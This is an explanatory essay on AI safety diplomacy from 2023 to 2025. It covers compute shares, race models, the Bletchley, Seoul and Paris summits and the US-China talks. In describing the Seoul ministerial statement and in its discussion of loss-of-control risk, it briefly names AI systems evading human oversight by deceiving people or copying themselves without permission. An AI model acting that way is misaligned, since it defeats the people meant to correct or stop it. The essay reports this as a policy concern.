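# AI safety between states: middle powers, transatlantic coordination and US-China talks on frontier risks

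## Why AI safety became a matter between states

AI safety diplomacy consists of the talks, declarations, testing arrangements and laws through which governments try to reduce large-scale dangers from advanced artificial intelligence. It took shape in November 2023, when Britain held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. By December 2026 it included official talks between Washington and Beijing. The United States and China build nearly all of the most capable systems, and other countries are affected by what those two governments, and a few companies under their jurisdiction, choose to build, release or withhold.

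Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks without separate training for each. Frontier risks are the large-scale dangers these models pose, chiefly cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes the first two as malicious use and the third as malfunction. Unlike malicious use, a malfunction can start in a well-run laboratory whose staff meant no harm, so there may be no culprit to catch.

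### Why the harms cross borders

Much of the world runs the same software, so a flaw that an AI model finds in a common program exposes hospitals and power companies in every country that uses it. By early 2026, AI agents had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions, according to Fattahi's (2026) summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

An infectious disease released in an attack spreads regardless of the attacker's nationality. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of experts who warned that as AI gets better at tasks such as pathogen design, attackers need less expertise. Fattahi adds that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse.

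No catastrophic loss of control over AI has yet occurred, so estimates of its likelihood rely on surveys. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. The paper treats loss of control as a public cost because it threatens both the developer and its rival.

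A government can regulate what companies sell at home, but it doesn't have the same power over a laboratory abroad. If that laboratory publishes an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), there is no physical shipment for customs officers to stop.

### Who has the computing power and the models

*Capability club*, an essay from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's supercomputing capacity at around 90% in February 2026. That agrees with an older count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. In May 2025, by its count, the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of the chips that train AI models) and China had 15%.

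Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, in an update of 27 October 2026, uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That would leave roughly 18% for everyone else, nearly twice the remainder in the older count. The difference does not show that middle powers are catching up, because the older count adds up clusters and the newer one follows chips across borders.

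The Chinese share is the least certain number in either count. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the cluster figures for China as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total.

Counts of leading models also change because the data behind them is revised. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, uses Epoch AI's hand-picked database of notable models, and Epoch AI keeps adding old models as well as new ones. This probably explains why ECFR's figure for 2024 is so much higher than the one in Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'*, a newspaper account of the previous year's index. Stanford also agreed to raise South Korea's 2025 total from five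 to eight after the country's science ministry asked for a review, as Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* reported. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a think-tank paper from September, repeats the ministry's later figures.

| Models released in | Source | United States and China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Asia Business Daily | 55 (40 and 15) | France 3; Canada, Israel, Saudi Arabia and South Korea 1 each |
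| 2024 | ECFR | 73 | 13 |
| 2025 | Stanford HAI, data of 12 February 2026 | 80 (50 and 30) | South Korea 5; Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong 1 each |
| 2025 | Brookings, September 2026 | 94 (59 and 35) | South Korea 8 |

A model on the list can still be behind the frontier. In August 2026, the best model from outside the two leading countries, South Korea's Motif 3, scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, a benchmark (Money Today, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was no longer the company's newest model, scored 63.

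### What counts as a middle power

Writers use "middle power" loosely. A workable definition is a state, or the EU acting as one, that has real economic or diplomatic weight but does not lead in frontier AI.

Britain meets both, but it has little control over the frontier work done on its soil. Although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, its parent company is American, and Stanford HAI lists DeepMind's research under Google. Britain does have its own safety institute, one of the first of these government bodies that test advanced AI models.

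France has Mistral, the best-known European developer, which according to Brookings relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft as an investor and customer. The EU counts as a middle power only when its members act together, which they do on market rules such as the AI Act but much less on industry or alliances. France can therefore be a middle power itself while preventing the EU from acting as one. For example, it at first opposed joining Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative that the EU entered in June 2026.

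India's influence comes from its population, its market and its diplomacy, including the AI summit it hosted in February 2026. ECFR counts India among the middle powers and describes its approach to AI governance as light-touch, which shows that being a middle power does not imply a particular view on safety.

The United Arab Emirates is the hard case. ECFR does not name it, its population is small, and its claim rests on energy and capital. Gulf money matters to the AI industry. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. That evidence is enough for the Emirates to qualify, though on a much narrower basis than the other four.

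### A race between two states

In this example, two states must each choose whether to develop frontier AI carefully, with time for testing, or fast. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means an outcome the state prefers. Each cell gives the result for the state choosing the row.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 |
| Fast | 4 | 1 |

A state gets a payoff of 4 by moving fast and 3 by being careful if its rival is careful. If its rival moves fast, those payoffs drop to 1 and 0. Moving fast is better either way, so both states do it and each gets 1, though each would get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to be careful do not help, because a state that believes its rival's promise gains by breaking its own.

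If a state that wins by rushing would also suffer the disaster that rushing makes more likely, its payoff falls from 4 to 2. Against a careful rival, care then yields 3 and speed only 2, so mutual care is stable, meaning that neither state gains by abandoning it alone. Against a fast rival, speed still yields 1 and care 0, so mutual speed is also stable.

The outcome then depends on what the two states expect of each other. If a state thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q*, care is worth 3*q* on average and speed is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Care is the better choice once *q* exceeds one half. (In the first version, speed was worth 1 + 3*q*, which is more than 3*q* whatever the value of *q*.) The second version still slightly understates the harm to a careful state whose rival chooses speed, since a disaster that crosses borders would hurt it too. If the value of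 care in that case falls from 0 to −1, the *q* needed to justify care rises from one half to two thirds.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) started the literature on AI races. In its model, each team picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If no team knows how capable anyone is, each chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams, *μ* is the weight of capability relative to risk-taking, and *e* is enmity, which reaches 1 when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster is one half. Adding two more teams raises it to three quarters, while halving the enmity between the original two lowers it to zero.

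Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive the same two cases as the invented example. Let *A* be the payoff for arriving first, *B* the payoff for arriving second, *x* the chance that a careful country beats one that rushes, and *c* the loss to both countries if either rushes. A country that rushes alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, the outcome is stable whether both countries are careful or both rush.

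Analysts disagree about which case describes the United States and China. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue for the second, which they call a trust dilemma, because a race would raise the risks of great-power war and loss of control over AI. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the crossover between the two cases at a 10% chance of disaster, if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good.

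Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In their model, if two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, a mutual pause becomes stable once the harm from losing control is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. A state does better to pause even while its rival races only once the harm reaches about 8.9 times that value. Between these thresholds, the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other to pause. When the rivals are unequal, the model also includes a case in which the leader prefers to pause and the laggard uses the chance to catch up.

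Nobody can measure these inputs, and leaders act on their beliefs about them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

### What talks, verification and outside pressure can change

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help competing companies cooperate. Each corresponds to a term in the example: trust (*q*), a large shared gain (the 3), low exposure for whoever is careful alone (the 0), a small advantage for whoever cheats (the 4) and a large shared loss if everyone rushes (the 1).

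Talks can raise *q*. They can also convince a government that a disaster would reach it too, which changes the 4 in its table to a 2. Each side must also know that the other believes this, which is hard to learn without meeting.

Verification, meaning checks on whether the other side is keeping its word, gives each side firmer grounds for trust. Fast verification also shortens the time a cheat can run ahead, which lowers the payoff of 4 for cheating and raises the payoff of 0 for being cheated. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, both racing and restraint are stable when it is moderate, and only restraint is stable when it is high. Restraint becomes harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because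 a cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest the results might carry over to the United States and China.

Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their two-team case, letting the teams know each other's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from one half to two thirds, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts corners. The results differ because their teams choose once and cannot respond to what they later see, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can. A long contest between states looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the older result is a reason to be careful about what inspectors reveal, because evidence that a rival is nearly level could speed up the race.

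Middle powers cannot order either leading state to slow down, but they can apply outside pressure that makes recklessness less rewarding, for instance by closing their markets to systems that fail safety tests. According to Brookings, access to the European market has already changed how large American technology companies behave. If such pressure cut the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 1, a state would need only one-third confidence that its rival would act carefully, instead of one half, to prefer care itself.

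### How much each instrument binds

Governments have used or proposed six main instruments. The table ranks them from least to most binding, based on what a government commits to and what it risks by breaking that commitment. The ranking is a judgement, and a badly drafted treaty can bind a government less than a good law.

| Instrument | What a government takes on | What follows if it backs out |
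|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A public statement of shared concern or intent | Embarrassment |
| Dialogue | Regular meetings between officials | The other side may stop attending |
| Incident channel | A promise to warn of serious AI incidents over a direct line | The other side learns late and trusts less |
| Joint testing | Sharing models, methods or results with foreign experts | Cooperation ends, but partners keep what they learned |
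| Domestic law | Enforceable rules for companies in its own market | Repeal takes a legislative fight at home; other states have no claim |
| Treaty | Legal duties towards other states | Breach of international law, and possible retaliation |

How much an agreement helps does not depend only on how binding it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, a declaration is almost useless because it does not change either side's payoffs. Where both sides already fear the same disaster, a modest arrangement such as the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026 might be enough to convince each side that the other is more likely than not to cooperate.

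Domestic law ranks high because regulators can fine companies, including foreign ones, as they can under the EU's AI Act. But it binds only companies that want to do business in the regulator's market, whereas a treaty can bind rival governments. Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control as evidence that adversaries will accept limits when they recognise a common danger, but add that the United States and China would need robust ways to share information and verify each other's commitments.

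## 2023 and 2024: the first summits and the first US-China talks

### The Bletchley Declaration

At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries and the EU agreed to a declaration on 1 November 2023. It is the least binding of the six instruments. The United States and China both signed, as did Britain, France, India and the United Arab Emirates. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

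The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) attributes the risks of frontier AI to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It identifies cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of greatest concern and states that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China signed this warning about loss of control six months before its diplomats met American officials to discuss it.

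The promises are much weaker than the warning. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop "respective risk-based policies" at home, to support an international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024. The phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" appear five times in total, and each country may classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. The signatories assigned developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. They did not prohibit any capability, require any tests or mention military AI.

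A side agreement at the summit had more practical effect. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that every country present would nominate experts to a panel on the science of AI risk, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, agreed to chair its first report. That project became the International AI Safety Report, which gave governments a common reference even after they stopped agreeing on policy.

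### Why Britain invited China

Members of Sunak's party objected to inviting China. Relations were already poor, and HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row* reported the decision during a dispute over alleged spying in Parliament. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, wanted China excluded because it was not part of the "free world". Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation. In a letter quoted in LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*, she wrote that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit.

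Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the technology.

Truss's argument would have been stronger against a treaty. The declaration contains almost nothing that a government could break, so China's record of compliance hardly mattered. The risk for Britain was that Chinese officials would gain access to sensitive discussions, so it divided the summit in two. Chinese officials were to join the first day but not the second, which The Independent described beforehand as a meeting of like-minded countries.

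At the end of the summit, Sunak announced that like-minded governments and AI companies would work together to test new models before release. Britain and the United States were setting up safety institutes to do the testing. China had helped identify the dangers of AI at the summit, but it was not part of the testing arrangement.

### Seoul: companies promise more than states

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, which made innovation and inclusivity common goals alongside safety. In an annexed statement of intent, they said their safety institutes, or equivalent bodies, would cooperate on research and testing.

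The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a more specific statement. It identified two kinds of capability that might make a model's risks severe: meaningful help for non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and an ability to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers set no thresholds for such risks in Seoul but said they would work on them before the next summit, in France. China took part in the ministerial session but did not sign the statement.

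The most exact promises came from industry. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Each undertook to do the following:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it could reduce them
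- explain how it would keep the risks below those thresholds
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so
- publish a safety framework covering these points by the French summit in February 2025

Promises not to build something are rare in this field, but each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and the commitments carried no penalty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks before the summit, so the pledge mostly confirmed their existing policies. The obligation was new for the other thirteen signatories.

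One of those was Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer. By signing, it accepted the idea of thresholds for severe risk, although the Chinese government accepted no text at the summit. MiniMax and 01.AI, also Chinese companies, joined later.

### The safety institutes and their Network

Britain launched the first AI safety institute at the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own the same week. Japan and Singapore followed in the first half of 2024, and Canada and South Korea in November. The institutes generally cannot stop a model's release, and most of their access to models depends on companies' consent. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it also enforces the AI Act. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and the Seoul statement of intent extended the idea to a larger group.

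On 20 and 21 November 2024, the American government brought that group to San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which served as its first chair. Some members, such as Australia and Kenya, did not yet have an institute and sent other officials. The members chose to work on research, testing, guidance, and helping countries at different levels of development to take part.

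The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already run a joint testing trial on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, to find out whether different governments would get the same results from the same model. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts that were not in a text it had been given, none of which is a frontier risk. They found that small differences in method could change the results. This was useful to learn early, because governments could hardly agree on a threshold if their tests gave different results.

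China was not a member of the Network. It had no single body that acted as a safety institute at the time, and the Network had grown out of the Seoul leaders' session, in which China did not take part. The table shows how China's role in the process shrank after Bletchley.

| Text or body | Who joined | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Signed |
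| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Attended, did not sign |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies; four more later | One company at first, three later |
| The Network, November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | None |

By the end of 2024, the summits could no longer do much about a race between the US and China, and addressing it depended on separate talks.

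### Woodside: one sentence with two meanings

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which the leaders endorse talks between their governments about "the risks of advanced AI systems" and about making AI safer.

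The Chinese version was looser. *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported an agreement to hold talks on AI and mentioned neither risk nor safety. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, noticed the difference at the time and called the result modest. The difference mattered more than it seemed to, because American officials left Woodside with a mandate to discuss dangers, while Chinese officials could reasonably claim a mandate to discuss anything to do with AI, including American policy towards China's AI industry.

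Some of the Americans had hoped for more. According to a May 2026 Los Angeles Times account of the talks, Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious at Woodside about setting up an emergency line for AI. The two governments did not agree on an incident channel until 2026.

### What happened in Geneva

The US-China talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, with about nine officials on each side. Before the meeting, a senior American official quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* said the aim was to lay groundwork and that no major deal was expected.

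Each government published its own account. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said that the American side had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* pointed out that the statement did not specify the misuse. The Chinese foreign ministry's readout, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and recorded a "stern stance" against American restrictions. Both sides acknowledged that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, but they announced no agreement or date for another meeting.

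Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation arrived with high hopes and wanted to discuss runaway AI, or loss of control. They said the Chinese officials treated this as an academic concern and soon turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad.

### Why Geneva failed

A common explanation is that the two governments sent the wrong people. Scott Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

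The official lists support only part of this. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, so he managed relations with Washington. But his delegation also included officials from the science and industry ministries and from China's internet regulator. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Neither was a laboratory scientist, and an August 2024 analysis in Project Syndicate described both as specialists in technology policy. The lists do not show who spoke at the talks, and Singer may well be right about that. Still, China sent officials from agencies that could have held a technical discussion if their government had wanted one.

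The dispute over export controls explains more. The United States restricted sales of high-end AI chips to China in October 2022. Before the Geneva meeting, an American official told the South China Morning Post (2024) that policies to protect technology were not up for discussion, which excluded the subject China cared about most. Singer adds that in 2024 the United States rejected the idea of "chips for safety", a bargain in which it would have eased the controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures.

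Beijing could easily distrust the American proposal to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, because Washington was also limiting China's computing power in the name of national security. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard an American initiative to limit any capability "as being a trap". He also thought that they found loss of control rather abstract, because China was focused on using AI in its economy and was less convinced that general intelligence was imminent.

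Center is less forgiving. He said in a WVIA radio interview, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), that the Chinese officials were professional and courteous but chose to seek geopolitical advantage instead of taking the risk seriously. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was also in Geneva, told the Los Angeles Times that he doubted China's claim that it wasn't interested in general intelligence. He pointed out that Chinese AI researchers follow American work closely and complain about lacking computing power.

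Sullivan and Center may both be right, since officials who think a danger is remote have little reason not to bargain over it. Remler's evidence is weaker on this point because it comes mostly from remarks by Chinese technologists in 2026 and concerns laboratories, whose views may have differed from those of the diplomats in 2024. China's signature at Bletchley shows that its government knew of the concern about control, though signing a declaration with 27 other countries required little of it. Americans supplied nearly all of the detailed accounts of the meeting. The Chinese government's short public readout confirms the complaint about restrictions but not the dismissal of runaway AI.

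The Americans went to Geneva hoping to convince China that a disaster caused by rushing AI development would affect it too. If the American accounts are right, the Chinese officials still saw a race in which the United States was ahead and was asking China to discuss limits on the pace of development.

In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that the meeting had no significant results but says that the two sides identified critical areas of risk for further work. According to The Japan Times (2024), both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent nightmares such as a computer starting a nuclear war. The risk of such a war was the only subject on which they later made progress.

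### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The United States and China each led a resolution on AI through the UN General Assembly. The American one, adopted on 21 March 2024, called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in the service of sustainable development and urged states not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The Chinese one, adopted on 1 July, dealt with capacity-building, or helping developing countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and access they need to use AI. It also called for a non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that fits China's complaint about export controls.

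The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote. More than 120 countries co-sponsored the American one, and more than 140 co-sponsored the Chinese one. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) notes that the two governments co-sponsored each other's resolutions.

The two General Assembly resolutions reflected real but narrow agreement. Washington accepted that poorer countries should share in the benefits of AI, and Beijing accepted the vocabulary of safety and trustworthiness. Each power was willing to support the other's language when it gave up nothing by doing so. But General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and both texts leave out military uses. Neither contains a limit on frontier models or a way for the two leading states to warn each other of danger.

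### What the Lima statement covers

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House readout, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) has nearly the same wording on nuclear weapons but adds "instead of AI", which the White House readout leaves implicit.

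Even this modest principle took more than a year to negotiate, Sullivan writes, though in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026) he said it took nearly a year. The Woodside and Lima meetings were a year and a day apart. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China had to depart from a partner's position to agree. China had also declined to endorse a document on military AI at a different conference in Seoul that September, as a reporter reminded Sullivan in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). Sullivan would not explain the change, saying only that the agreement had not existed at Woodside and now did.

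The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Some later descriptions have overstated its scope. The Los Angeles Times, for example, wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. That is a much larger system, and it includes the sensors, communications and analysis on which a leader relies, which the leaders did not mention. An AI system could misread radar data and report an incoming attack, and a president with minutes to decide could believe the report and order a launch. The AI's error would have started a war, but both governments would have kept to the Lima sentence because a human made the decision.

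The leaders also did not define "human control". It could mean that a person weighs independent evidence, or only that a person presses a button when a computer recommends it. The statement does not cover conventional weapons or cyberattacks, even where these might lead to nuclear war, and it does not commit any other nuclear power. It sets no schedule for further talks and does not require either country to report an accident. Because it is a political statement in two parallel readouts and not a treaty, a later president could drop it without breaching international law.

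The new statement does not limit arsenals either. Sullivan told the reporters in Lima that it falls under nuclear risk reduction, the practices that help states avoid mistakes and miscalculation, while arms control concerns how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, cited estimates of about 500 Chinese warheads, up from 350 in 2021, against 3,708 American ones.

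The Lima principle has no provision for verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but Sullivan notes that it is much harder to count algorithms, and harder still to discover everything a given algorithm can do. To check compliance, inspectors would have to examine the software and procedures of a nuclear command system, which are among the last things either state would show a rival.

For this promise, the gap may not matter much. Neither leader has an obvious reason to want a machine to make the decision for him, and Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand it over. Both governments already preferred what they were confirming, which is probably why they could agree on it even as Xi complained about chip export controls at the same meeting and Biden defended them. A promise to slow the development of frontier AI would be different, because a state could gain by secretly breaking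 it. The Lima agreement offers little guidance on how to make such a promise credible.

### What survived the change of administration

At the end of 2024, the officials who had built these arrangements saw them as foundations for later work. The companies' safety frameworks were due at the French summit, the Network had a work plan, and Sullivan described Lima as a start that he hoped others would carry forward. He answered "No, obviously not" when asked in Lima whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurances.

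Sullivan later told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Donald Trump's team to continue the dialogue with China, but that its members took a more laissez-faire view and did not seem particularly interested. The Geneva talks were still the only official US-China dialogue on AI in May 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, and The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reported that the dialogue had been halted for two years as of that September.

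The technical arrangements lasted better. The American safety institute and the Network survived under new names, and the expert panel kept publishing its report. Neither Washington nor Beijing withdrew the Lima statement, and they reached a further understanding on military decisions in 2026. The export controls, which the Biden administration had refused to negotiate in Geneva, were later loosened. By February 2026, the Trump administration had decided to let some advanced chips go to China, as Sullivan complained in his PBS interview. Official talks on AI safety were still suspended, so Beijing had won part of what it had wanted in 2024 without having to discuss runaway AI.

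## 2025: the Paris summit and the transatlantic split

France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Donald Trump had returned to the White House three weeks earlier. The French organisers dropped "safety" from the title and called the event the AI Action Summit. Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The size made consensus harder to reach but helped France attract investors.

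### What France wanted

Anne Bouverot, who organised the summit for President Emmanuel Macron, told French legislators at a hearing a few days before it opened that she wanted to make AI more concrete for people. She also said she had a clear economic goal, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). The summit had five themes: public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety came under trust, and the agenda did not mention the possibility of losing control of an AI system.

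France had an argument for this choice as well as an interest in it. In July 2024, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment wrote that France resisted the American and British habit of treating AI as a security matter. They said France worried that other countries would accept security-focused rules to get access to the technology, even if those rules concentrated development in a few states. They added that France would have to persuade others that it was not simply protecting its own would-be champions.

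Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, much of it for data centres. Piquard's *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés*, in Le Monde, reports that he called this the French equivalent of Stargate, an American data-centre project whose backers had promised $500 billion over four years. The two sums are roughly proportional to population, since the United States has about five times as many people as France, but Stargate was one of many American projects, while Macron's figure added up the pledges of many investors. The largest pledges were €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian firm Brookfield.

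Macron's main selling point was electricity. France exported 90 terawatt-hours in 2024, equal to a constant supply of about 10 gigawatts, and he told investors they could plug in. He said nuclear reactors produced more than 75% of the country's power. The grid operator's figure for 2024 was about 67%, though low-carbon sources together supplied around 95%.

He also urged European companies to buy from European developers such as Mistral, which planned its own data centre in France. Later in 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral at a valuation of €11.7 billion, according to the newspaper l'Opinion.

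Mistral and the French government had both lobbied for softer rules in the EU's AI Act. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, defended the French view to legislators in March 2025, saying that the law should govern the uses of AI and not the technology itself (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025). That approach suits a medical device or a hiring tool but fits frontier risks badly, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen can do so whatever its developer sells it for.

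On 31 January 2025 France announced a body to test AI models, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI (INESIA). It links four existing organisations: the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government team of digital experts. The secretariat for national defence and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise steer it together. INESIA is a network with no legal status of its own, so it began with much less independence than the British institute.

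France had also sought Beijing's cooperation before the summit. During Xi Jinping's visit to Paris in May 2024, eight days before the US-China talks in Geneva, he and Macron adopted a joint declaration on AI and global governance. The two governments promised to promote safe and trustworthy AI, and China agreed to take part in the French summit. Macron told the Paris audience that he wanted to work with American, Chinese and Indian companies "whatever the geopolitics will be".

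### The declaration and its signatories

The summit declaration, whose English text the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, has six priorities. They are wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, environmental sustainability and international coordination. Its practical measures are few:

- a platform to support public-interest AI, founded by nine governments, including those of France, Germany, India and Kenya
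- an observatory on AI's use of energy, with the International Energy Agency
- a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs

The signatories also repeated a promise made at the United Nations to start a global dialogue on AI governance and set up an independent scientific panel.

The signatories promised nothing new on frontier risks. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", which covers problems such as disinformation. The declaration does not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. A footnote in the French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), limits the text to civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits.

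The public-interest platform did receive funding. A foundation called Current AI started with €400 million from governments and companies, according to Chappaz. Before the summit, the chair of the parliamentary committee had spoken of €2.5 billion over five years.

Fifty-eight states signed the Paris statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. Reports of "sixty countries" include those two. Of the 28 states that had signed at Bletchley, 22 also signed in Paris. The six that did not were the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Every founding member of the Network of safety institutes signed except the United States and Britain.

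China, which had accepted no text at Seoul, rejoined the signatories in Paris. It had little reason to refuse, since the declaration endorsed open models, help for developing countries and a role for the United Nations, all of which Beijing already supported.

### Why Washington and London refused

The American government gave no official reason for refusing to sign, as the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, noted, and accounts of its objections differ. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *The Paris Summit*, published by the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, also lists the environment and the role of the UN, but adds references to existential risk. The final text contains no such references, so they cannot explain why the Americans refused to sign it. Either the Americans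 objected to an earlier draft and had the references removed, or the account is wrong on that point.

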